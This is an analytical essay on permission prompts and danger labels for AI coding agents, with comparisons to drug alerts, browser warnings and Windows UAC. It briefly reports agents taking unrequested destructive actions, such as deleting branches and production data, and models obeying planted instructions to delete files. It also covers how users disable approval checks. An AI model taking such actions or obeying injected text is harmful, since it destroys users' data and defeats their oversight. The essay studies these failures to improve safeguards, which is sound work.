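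Other features of the experiment may instead have raised the 13.6% figure. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes look like ordinary work. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server, for example, was acting on a plausible reading of the user's request. So developers protecting their own code may catch an obviously disastrous command more than 13.6% of the time, but a subtle one less often than that.

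Manual approval also lets serious harm through in real work, though the evidence is less precise. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm on the scale of deleting production data. The rate in ordinary use is far lower, because the sample included only flagged sessions. The figure also doesn't show how often users catch harmful actions when prompted, because some of these actions may have run without a prompt, under a permission the user had granted earlier.

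### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too.

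We can't tell from an approval rate which explanation is right. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. One reads every prompt and refuses nine of the dangerous calls, along with 21 harmless ones that aren't what she wanted. The other barely looks and refuses one dangerous call by luck, along with 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of their prompts, but the first user catches 90% of the dangerous calls and the second catches 10%.

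The planted command in Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the right answer. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, which is much closer to the careless user's rate than to the careful user's. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts in general. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, they were still four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, their refusal rate for the dangerous command had fallen to 5%, close to the 3% for prompts in general. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two groups of people, but it suggests that by then very few testers could have been paying attention to what the prompt said.

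Both explanations can therefore be true. Most requests do deserve approval, and people click without reading, probably in large part for that reason. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a long run of approvals doesn't prove that the user trusts the agent or wants it to act alone in future.

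Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so the same people who approve nearly every command evidently do read and refuse some things. This doesn't mean they would catch 39% of dangerous commands if they read them as carefully, because users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as being too complicated or solving the wrong problem. A first plan also deserves rejection more often than the command `list_files` does.

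Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared what agents show users when asking for approval. Plans and previews of file changes gave the most information. Prompts for single commands, by far the most common kind, gave the least, typically just the raw command on one line. A user can understand a plan to "remove duplicate spreadsheets from the shared folder" more easily than the resulting command, which may be a string of abbreviations.

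Even a user who reads every word of such a command may not learn what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command without its effects. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file `setup.py` contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The prompt for "budget-2019.xlsx" names the file correctly but does not show that no other copy exists. Some apparent inattention may therefore be a sensible response to prompts that are not worth reading. Adding more text may not solve the problem, since, according to the practitioner study, more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

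Some users who stop reading prompts still watch the agent and interrupt it. Resilient Cyber summarizes Anthropic research in which new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who more often let it run without prompts, interrupted in about 9%. Interrupting can stop an agent that has misunderstood its task before it wastes an hour, but it is too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

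### Doctors who override alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92.2%, in 2020.

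That rate is close to the approval rate for agents' commands, and it can be read in the same two ways. Rates like it led Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, to review research on whether overrides were appropriate as well as how often they happened. The Saudi doctors' reasons for overriding suggest that many had taken in the warning. The most common, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1% said that they would adjust the dose as recommended. These reasons may not all be reliable, since a doctor in a hurry can pick one as thoughtlessly as a user can click "Allow".

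The surest way to tell a justified override from a careless one is to check the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports this check for 382 alerts from a hospital system that had raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. The researchers judged only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them would have been right more than nine times out of ten. The share of relevant alerts across the whole system is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode.

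Needless alerts can also do harm without causing fatigue, because people may follow them. In the same sample, doctors followed 182 of the 382 alerts. Only 28 of the 382 were relevant, so doctors followed at least 154 irrelevant alerts, and some patients may have gone without a suitable drug as a result. Needless prompts can mislead an agent's user in the same way. A user who sees a destructive warning on `list_files` may believe it and refuse, and the agent then has to do the clean-up without knowing what is in the folder.

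### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Akhawe and Felt's field study is the strongest evidence that people don't ignore every warning. In May and June 2013, they recorded what users did after 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The browsers warned about sites that carry malicious software, about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away passwords, and about sites whose certificate failed a check. Each warning filled the page and let the user continue anyway. The table shows how often users continued.

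| Kind of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, a clear majority of users turned back. These were ordinary people at their own computers, so the doubts about laboratory studies don't apply. In two laboratory studies of slightly older versions of Firefox's certificate warning, 55% to 80% of participants continued, compared with 33% here.

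Reliability accounts for much of the difference between the rows. Google's list of malicious and phishing sites had so few errors that Akhawe and Felt treat nearly every warning based on it as correct. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, because a browser usually cannot tell an attack from a badly configured website. Earlier research they cite found that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites with certificates triggered a false warning. Users who saw both kinds of warning heeded the more reliable kind more often, as the students in the alarm experiment did.

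Repetition may help to explain why users dismissed Chrome's certificate warning so much more often than Firefox's. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record one dismissal out of two warnings, a rate of 50%, while Chrome would record nine out of ten. Part of the 37-point gap therefore comes from counting repeat visits, though Chrome's users also had more chances to grow tired of the warning. Up to 15 points could come from some important sites where Chrome blocked users from continuing, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Extra clicks seem to have made little difference. Of the Firefox users who had clicked twice to get past the warning, 84% also made the required third click.

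An agent's prompts are far more frequent than the successful browser warnings. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings during the study averaged about three in five weeks, whereas Anthropic describes developers who make dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Refusing an agent's call is also more disruptive because it holds up the user's own work, while someone who turns back from a suspicious website can usually find another. And users of coding agents tend to be technical people, who may be less likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with programmers, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing.

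Accurate labels can make prompts rarer and a larger share of them worth reading. Even then, an agent's prompts would be less reliable signs of danger than malware warnings, because users want most of the deletions they ask for.

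## When do users switch approval off?

Approval prompts take up time even when nobody reads them, so a user who has approved fifty listings in a row may look for a way to stop the prompts. Many of these ways also remove the prompt before a deletion. The host then no longer acts on the "destructive" label on `delete_file`, so the label gives no protection even though it is correct.

### From allowing one command to skipping every check

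Claude Code users can reduce prompting in narrow or broad ways. A plain "Yes" approves only the call on the screen. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow-rule, which lets matching calls run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule saved this way for a shell command applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Users can also write broader rules by hand or choose a mode that skips the checks.

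| What the user allows | Example | What also runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One command | `npm test *`, which runs a project's tests | Whatever the project's files later define as its tests |
| One MCP tool | `delete_file` | The deletion of any file, because the rule cannot specify arguments |
| All tools from one server | `mcp__files__*` | `delete_file` along with `list_files` |
| A whole interpreter | `python:*` | Anything a Python program can do |
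| Everything | `bypassPermissions` mode | Nearly every call, whatever its label |

In each row, the user can lose prompts that a correct label would have triggered. A user who tires of prompts for `list_files` and allows the whole file server also loses the prompt for `delete_file`, even though only `list_files` was mislabeled. The loss is less obvious with an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A user who allows all Python commands may still see a prompt before `rm`, the shell's delete command, but a one-line Python program can delete the same file without a prompt.

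According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a mode for users who don't want to approve each file edit also approves `rm` inside the working folder. The agent could therefore delete a file there, such as "budget-2019.xlsx", without asking the user.

Bypass mode removes the most approval prompts. When a user first starts it, a one-time dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does. A few calls still require approval, such as an `rm` command aimed at the user's home folder, and rules that forbid a command still block it. Anthropic advises using the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

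Users sometimes move to broad rules because narrow ones fail. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer reports allowing more than 80 command patterns and still getting prompts. Claude Code often joins several commands into one line, and in the developer's experience it compared the rules only with the whole line. After a week of trying different spellings of the rules, the developer concluded that narrow rules don't work for such lines. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, Claude Code checks each part of the line separately and runs the line if the rules cover every part.

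### How many users have reduced prompting

In June 2026, when manual approval was still the default, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic's usage data. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

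A larger group, 62% of users, had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is a poor measure of how much protection users had lost, because someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a test command, counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt.

A better guide is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. Even this may understate the share of use without effective checks, because it excludes sessions where a broad allow-rule had almost the same effect. But some bypass sessions probably ran in containers, where a bad call could do little harm.

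In auto mode, now the default for most users, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

### Why over-labeling may not be the cause

None of these figures shows that wrong labels led users to switch approval off. Claude Code runs a built-in list of read-only shell commands without asking, including the one that lists a folder's contents, so most of the shell prompts that users turned off were probably for commands that can change something. Labeling such a command risky is correct, even if the particular call is harmless.

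Some users want the agent to work unattended, so they would find even a justified prompt a nuisance. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Anthropic that he runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A prompt could have held up that work until morning. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, complained instead that maintaining lists of approved commands was tedious. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so their accounts illustrate possible motives but don't show how common they are.

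New users also provide some evidence that fatigue isn't the only reason people switch approval off. They let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an earlier Anthropic study. Few of them can have had time to tire of Claude Code's prompts, though some may have brought the habit from another agent. Fatigue could explain why the share rises with experience, but so could growing trust in the agent.

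Some users restrict the agent instead. A Model Context Protocol blog post reports that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server. If the tools are labeled correctly, these users don't need approval prompts for changes on GitHub, because the agent has no tool that can make them. The 17% is a share of users and the 25% is a share of sessions in a different product, so the two figures don't show which choice is more popular. The post also reports that, among MCP users, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on isolation, while companies want more detailed labels than the protocol now offers.

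### Hosts that never had an approval step

A user can switch off approval only if the host's developer has built an approval step. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub. Of those the study could classify, 37.2% had a blocking approval step, which holds a call until the user answers.

The most common design, in 40.0% of hosts, keeps a log and lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, but has no approval step for individual calls. Once the user has enabled `delete_file` in such a host, the model can delete any file the tool can reach. Another 20.0% of hosts have neither an approval step nor a way to disable tools. The chat application NextChat, for example, passes the model's request directly to the tool and logs it. ChatMCP, by contrast, shows a dialog that the user must answer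 before each call runs.

A language model did most of the classification, reading up to 20 relevant files from each project for each set of questions. Its answers matched the researchers' in 96.5% of cases when they checked 30 random projects, so misreading probably explains little of the result. Counting projects rather than people is a bigger limitation. A project with ten stars on GitHub counts as much as one with millions of users, and 21.6% of the projects are tools for building or testing AI systems. The code also doesn't show how often users see the prompts, and Yao and colleagues found that most of the 41 hosts they audited had no prompts by default.

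Users who turn off an approval step have usually seen some prompts first, and better labels might have led them to keep it on. If a host has no approval step, better labels change nothing until the developer writes code that acts on them. Some developers may have left the step out for fear of annoying users, but Majeed and colleagues studied code and did not ask developers why.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

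Microsoft faced a similar problem after it released Windows Vista in 2007. On 75% of machines the only account had full administrator rights, so any program could change the system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked the user to approve each system-level change. In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi later published figures on how this had worked.

In this case, over-labeling caused many of the prompts. Much Windows software requested administrator rights it didn't need, and UAC prompted the user each time. In the first months, 775,312 different programs triggered prompts, and people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. By August 2008, developers had fixed enough software to reduce the number of programs to 168,149, a fall of 78%. The share of sessions with a prompt fell much less, from 50% to 33%. Windows itself caused about 40%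 of all prompts, so fixing other companies' programs could solve only part of the problem. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people install fewer programs as a computer gets older.

Users approved 89% of prompts in the original Windows Vista and 91% after its first major update. If the update had mainly removed needless prompts, users should have had reason to refuse a larger share of the rest, and the approval rate should have fallen. Perhaps users kept approving out of habit, or perhaps the remaining prompts were as harmless as the ones removed. Fathi worried about this habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt.

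Fathi acknowledged that some expert users had turned UAC off. The editor of *Maximum PC* claimed that most users did so within moments. A Microsoft employee checked this claim against data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. Loud complaints had made turning it off seem more common than it was. But Vista's off switch was hard to find and its prompts were much rarer than an agent's, and the 12% of sessions without UAC is still about half the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode.

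Vista offered only two choices, all prompts or none. Windows 7 added settings in between. By default, it still asked when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Before the release, a Microsoft executive promised users about a third fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

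Microsoft tested the new default on two groups of ordinary users, one with the new setting and one with every prompt. Jon DeVaan explained in *Update on UAC* that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session. This happened in about one session in 24 with the new setting and one in 6.7 with every prompt. The groups showed no meaningful difference in malware infections, but DeVaan did not give their sizes, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. He also didn't say how many people in each group turned UAC off, so the test shows that fewer prompts annoyed people less, but not whether they kept more people protected.

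Under the new default, a malicious program already on the computer could turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. After users complained, Microsoft made any change to the UAC level require approval, as its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* describes.

An agent can exceed UAC's limit of two prompts almost immediately. The clean-up task produces 51 prompts when `list_files` is over-labeled. Users may tolerate more prompts from an agent that is doing their work for them, but nobody has published a comparable threshold for agents.

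### How much switching off cancels better labels (author's calculation)

If a team labels more tools dangerous, some users may respond to the extra prompts by turning the checks off. Prompting stops a dangerous call only if the checks are on, the tool has the right label and the reviewer refuses. The share of dangerous calls that it stops is therefore

protection = (1 − d) × s × r

where d is the share of use with checks off, s is the share of dangerous tools labeled as such, and r is the catch rate. The formula assumes that dangerous calls are as common with the checks off as with them on, that agents call all dangerous tools equally often, and that r stays the same.

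Take 1,000 dangerous calls, with d at 25% and s at 0.90. The checks are on for 750 of the calls, and 675 of those trigger a prompt. Raising s to 0.99 increases the number of prompts to about 743. To find the value of d that cancels this gain, set the two levels of protection equal:

(1 − d) × 0.99 × r = 0.75 × 0.90 × r

The catch rate cancels out, which leaves 1 − d = 0.675 / 0.99 ≈ 0.682, so d is about 32%. The team gains nothing if the stricter labels lead users to switch off checks in another 7% of all use, or one in eleven of the sessions that still had checks.

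The catch rate affects how many more calls the better labels would stop. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of dangerous calls, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the better labels would raise the number stopped from about 92 to about 101 in 1,000.

Nobody has measured how much over-labeling increases d, so the calculation can't show whether a seven-point rise is likely. But changes close to that size can happen quickly. The share of Claude Code users with hand-written allow-rules grew by about five points in five weeks, whatever the cause.

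The 25% figure may also be the wrong starting point, because it is a share of sessions, not of dangerous calls. An agent that never waits for approval can do more in a session. If bypass sessions contained twice as many dangerous calls as other sessions on average, 40% of all dangerous calls would run without checks. A rise in that share to about 45% would then cancel the benefit of the better labels.

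With d at 25%, even perfect labels would produce prompts for only 750 of the 1,000 dangerous calls. Keeping s at 0.90 and reducing d to 15% would produce prompts for 765. A host can help by making it easy to turn off prompts for `list_files` alone, so that an annoyed user has less reason to turn them off for `delete_file` too.

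## How likely must danger be before a tool is labeled dangerous?

The description of `sync_folder`, "Keeps two folders identical", leaves about a 30% chance that the tool deletes files. Whoever labels the tool has to decide whether 30% is enough to call it dangerous. The answer depends on how much harm each kind of wrong label does, and a standard rule from machine learning converts the two amounts of harm into a threshold.

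### The standard rule

Let p be the probability that a tool is dangerous. Labeling a dangerous tool safe, a false negative, costs C_FN. Labeling a harmless tool dangerous, a false positive, costs C_FP. Assume for now that correct labels cost nothing. The label "safe" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The label "dangerous" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. "Dangerous" is the cheaper label when

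(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the threshold that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived for any decision between two classes.

Suppose a false alarm on `sync_folder` would cost $10 in needless prompts over the tool's life, and a missed danger would cost $90. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the tool has a 30% chance of being dangerous, labeling it safe has an expected cost of $27, and labeling it dangerous has an expected cost of $7. It should be labeled dangerous even though it is probably harmless. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

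| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

A threshold of 50% means choosing whichever label is more likely to be correct. That minimizes the number of errors, but it minimizes their cost only if both kinds of error cost the same. Many programs nevertheless use 50% by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is "most likely not optimal" for a particular task.

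The threshold can also be above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to kidneys from deceased donors, where a program decides whether to offer a kidney in the usual order. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of that order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the program keeps a kidney in the usual order only if the estimated probability that this is right is at least two-thirds.

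The base rate affects p, even though it does not appear in the formula. Suppose a reader estimates a 30% chance that `sync_folder` is dangerous, in a collection where 10% of tools are. If the same description turns up in a collection where only 2% are dangerous, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate lowers the estimate to about 7%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the tool should be labeled safe there. The correction assumes that dangerous tools have the same kinds of description in both collections, and that harmless tools do too.

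### The threshold for a prompt (author's derivation)

The example above assumed that a correct label causes no loss. But even when a call is dangerous, an approval prompt takes the user's time, and the user may approve the call anyway. The rule therefore needs three quantities: the loss from prompting the user (c), the loss if a harmful call runs (L) and the fraction of harmful calls the user rejects when prompted (r). From here on, p is the probability that the call about to run is harmful.

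If the host does not ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the prompt costs c, and the harmful call still gets through with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is cheaper when

p × r × L > c

so the threshold is

p > c / (rL)

This is a special case of the standard rule. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that the rule still applies when correct decisions have costs, as long as one subtracts them from the costs of the corresponding errors. Prompting before a harmless call costs c more than not prompting, and failing to prompt before a harmful call costs rL − c more than prompting. Substituting these differences into the standard formula gives c / (c + rL − c), which is c / (rL).

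Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds, including the time to get back to other work, and the user's time is worth $90 an hour. Each prompt then costs $0.50. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who refuses 13.6% of dangerous calls, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

| Loss from a harmful call | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, r = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | about 0.037% (1 in 2,720) |
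| $50 | 1% (1 in 100) | about 7.4% (1 in 14) |

The threshold is higher when the reviewer is poor, because each prompt prevents less harm for the same price. For very small losses, it exceeds 100%, which means a prompt isn't worthwhile even if the call is certain to cause the loss. At r = 0.136, this is true of any loss under $3.68.

A prompt can be worth its cost and still leave the user badly protected. A call with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss is far above both thresholds, and without a prompt its expected loss is $100. The weaker reviewer's prompt costs $0.50 and prevents $13.60 of that loss on average, leaving $86.40. The threshold shows only whether asking is better than not asking. A backup or a read-only password may be worth far more here than the prompt.

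With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is c / L. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a language model that can act on its own decision or refer it to a person. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as the person's time, the model should refer any decision with more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

A prompt can cost much more than $0.50 if the agent waits a long time for an answer. If an overnight task stops at a prompt and the delay costs $10, the threshold for a possible $50 loss is 20%, even with a perfect reviewer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a similar tradeoff for a robot that has broken down and can either attempt a repair or ask a person first. A successful repair costs 1 unit and a wrong one costs 10. If a question costs 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right.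 At 6 units it should ask only below 24%, and at 10 units it should never ask.

### When refusing a harmless call is expensive

The formula c / (rL) omits any loss from refusing a harmless call beyond the time spent on the prompt. In practice people do refuse harmless calls, which can stop useful work.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with several prompt designs. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45%, and refused about 8% of legitimate requests. The catch rate is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps partly because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

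To include these refusals, let f be the share of harmless calls that the reviewer refuses and K the cost of each such refusal. Asking then has an additional expected cost of (1 − p) × f × K, and the threshold becomes

p > (c + fK) / (rL + fK)

Suppose a refused harmless call costs $20 in lost work. With the experiment's rates of 45% and 8.3%, the threshold rises from 2.2% to about 9% for a $50 loss and from 0.011% to 0.048% for a $10,000 loss. Under the simple formula, prompts would therefore start at about a quarter of the right probability in both cases.

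Better prompts don't necessarily remove this cost. The best design in the experiment raised the catch rate to about 76%, but participants also refused about 14% of legitimate requests. With the same $20 and $50, its threshold is about 8%, close to the conventional prompt's, though it would stop many more of the harmful calls that reach a reviewer. This comparison assumes that reading either prompt costs $0.50, but a more informative prompt may take longer to read.

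### A separate threshold for each kind of harm

With the same reviewer, the threshold for a $50 loss is 200 times the threshold for a $10,000 loss, so no single threshold suits both. Suppose a host with the weaker reviewer and no extra cost for refusals uses a threshold of 1% for every call. It doesn't prompt the user before a call with a 0.5% chance of losing $10,000, although a prompt would prevent $6.80 of loss on average. It does prompt the user before a call with a 2% chance of losing $50, although that prompt costs 50 cents and prevents only about 14 cents of loss on average.

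Banks face the same problem with credit cards, because a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. In Elkan's example, wrongly refusing a customer costs the bank $20, catching a fraud is worth $20, and a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A bank can apply a different threshold to each payment because it always knows the amount, whereas a host seldom knows what a file is worth.

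The host can at least set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, since deleting a temporary file, deleting a production database, sending an email and moving money have very different typical losses. The protocol's `destructiveHint` has only two values, so whoever sets it must apply one threshold to every kind of harm. If a tool can do several kinds of harm, the expected losses add up. For example, a call with a 0.5% chance of a $50 loss and a 0.004% chance of a $10,000 loss falls below both of the perfect reviewer's thresholds, but its total expected loss is $0.65, more than the prompt costs.

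L must be the average loss, including rare disasters. In the earlier example of many $50 losses and a single $500,000 one, a team that had seen only the small losses would set its threshold about a hundred times too high.

### A tool that can destroy and a call that does

The 0.005% threshold applies to the probability that a particular call does harm, which is much lower than the probability that the tool can do harm. `delete_file` can certainly delete files, for example, but the user wanted nearly all of its deletions. So even a threshold this low doesn't imply that nearly every tool deserves a prompt.

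The two probabilities combine by multiplication. Let a be the probability that the tool can do the harm at all, and h the probability, if it can, that a given call does harm that the user would have refused. The probability for the call is then

p = a × h

For `sync_folder`, a is 30%. If h is one in 1,000, as in the earlier `delete_file` example, p is 0.03%. For `delete_file`, a is 100%, so p is 0.1%. The table uses the thresholds for a $0.50 prompt.

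| Possible loss and reviewer | Threshold | `sync_folder`, p = 0.03% | `delete_file`, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, perfect reviewer | 0.005% | Prompt | Prompt |
| $10,000, r = 0.136 | 0.037% | No prompt | Prompt |
| $50, perfect reviewer | 1% | No prompt | No prompt |

In the last row, prompting costs more than it saves, even though `delete_file` is certainly destructive. With these numbers, the host would show 1,000 prompts, at a total cost of $500, to prevent one $50 loss.

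Someone who labels tools needs a threshold for a, not for p. Dividing the prompt threshold by h gives

a > c / (r × L × h)

For a $10,000 loss and an h of one in 1,000, the threshold is 5% with a perfect reviewer and about 37% with the weaker one. At 30%, `sync_folder` should be labeled dangerous if users read their prompts carefully, and safe if they behave like Anthropic's testers. These thresholds are also easier to use than 0.005%, because a person who reads a description can plausibly tell a 5% chance from a 40% chance, but not one in 20,000 from one in 2,720.

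The value of h varies from call to call. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, checks where a `git push` command will send code, because pushing to the team's private repository is routine but pushing to a public destination is a leak. Before `git reset --hard`, which throws away unsaved changes, it checks whether there are any. A fixed label has to be based on the average h over all such calls, which may be far too high for most of them and far too low for a few.

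How users phrase their requests matters too. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models tasks such as checking a bank balance and counted the tools each model used without needing them. Precise requests led to almost no unneeded calls, but vaguer ones led to many, and the average over all requests was about 0.7 per task. Most of the harm in these tests was unnecessary access to private data, so the result doesn't measure unwanted deletions. But it suggests that h is higher when users say "sort out my files" than when they name a file.

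Hostile text can raise h much further. When Yao and colleagues planted instructions to delete a second note, four models followed them at least once, and those models did so in 479 of their 960 runs. At an h of about 50%, a $0.50 prompt is worthwhile for any loss above about $7.40, even with the weaker reviewer. This value of h applies only to runs that contain planted text, so a team would have to weight it by how often its agents encounter such text.

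Systematic errors in the estimate shift the threshold. If a language model's estimates of danger from tool descriptions are always five percentage points too low, a nominal threshold of 5% is really a threshold of 10%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found larger errors when they used eight models' behavior to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but the inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. The tasks included loan approvals and hotel bookings, so the size of the error may differ for tool labels. Elkan points out that some classifiers estimate probabilities badly but still rank cases correctly. With such a classifier, a team can find a usable cut-off by testing the scores on tools whose effects it already knows.

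### Why complaints reveal only one of the errors

A badly chosen threshold is hard to correct from experience because the two errors produce very different amounts of feedback. If a tool marked read-only deletes someone's spreadsheet, the user may eventually notice and report it. If `list_files` is marked destructive, the user clicks "Allow" and has no lost file to report.

Suppose a registry has labeled 10 dangerous tools safe and 90 harmless tools dangerous. Over a year, users report losses from three of the 10 and report nothing about the 90. The registry's staff see three errors, all false negatives, so they lower the threshold for labeling a tool dangerous. The next year, 150 harmless tools are labeled dangerous, and users still don't complain about any of them. The staff would never learn from reports alone that they had lowered the threshold too far.

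Users complain about prompts, but usually to the maker of the host and about prompts in general, so their complaints don't identify which tools have the wrong label. The developer who had allowed more than 80 command patterns, for example, blamed the way Claude Code matched its rules. False negatives can also stay hidden for a long time, since most calls to a mislabeled tool do no harm. Feedback about them is therefore late and incomplete, but there is almost no feedback about false positives unless someone collects it.

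In 1975, computer scientists described the opposite pattern in a closely related problem and used it to argue that software should refuse access by default.

### The case for assuming the worst

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody can open a file unless a rule allows it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

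They gave two reasons, in a passage reprinted in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017). First, the designers of a large system will not properly consider everything in it, and anything they overlook is safer with access refused than allowed. Second, mistakes that refuse access are easier to find. People who need the access will complain, so the error is "quickly detected", while an error that allows access "may go unnoticed" in normal use.

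Applied to tools, the principle means treating a tool as destructive until someone shows otherwise. The Model Context Protocol's defaults do this for tools without hints. The argument about overlooked cases carries over well, because nearly half of the remote tools from publishers other than the largest have no hints. The thresholds above also support this default when the possible loss is large. If 10% of unlabeled tools can cause a $10,000 loss, and one in 1,000 calls to those tools would do so, then prompting for every unlabeled tool is worthwhile with a perfect reviewer, because 10% is above that reviewer's threshold of 5%. The default also gives developers of harmless tools a reason to add labels, although it gives careless developers the same reason to claim that a tool is read-only.

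### The case against

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an over-cautious access rule is easy to correct because it stops people from working, so they complain. An over-cautious tool label is harder to correct because users are less likely to complain about a prompt that only delays them for a moment.

A prompt protects less than a refusal does. A closed file stays closed until someone changes a rule, but a prompted call runs as soon as the user approves it, and users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts. Prompting for an unlabeled tool therefore prevents only the share of harm that users catch, r. At r = 0.136, with a possible loss of $10,000, prompting is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool is dangerous exceeds 37%. If 10% of a group of unlabeled tools are dangerous, prompting for all of them would cost more than it saves.

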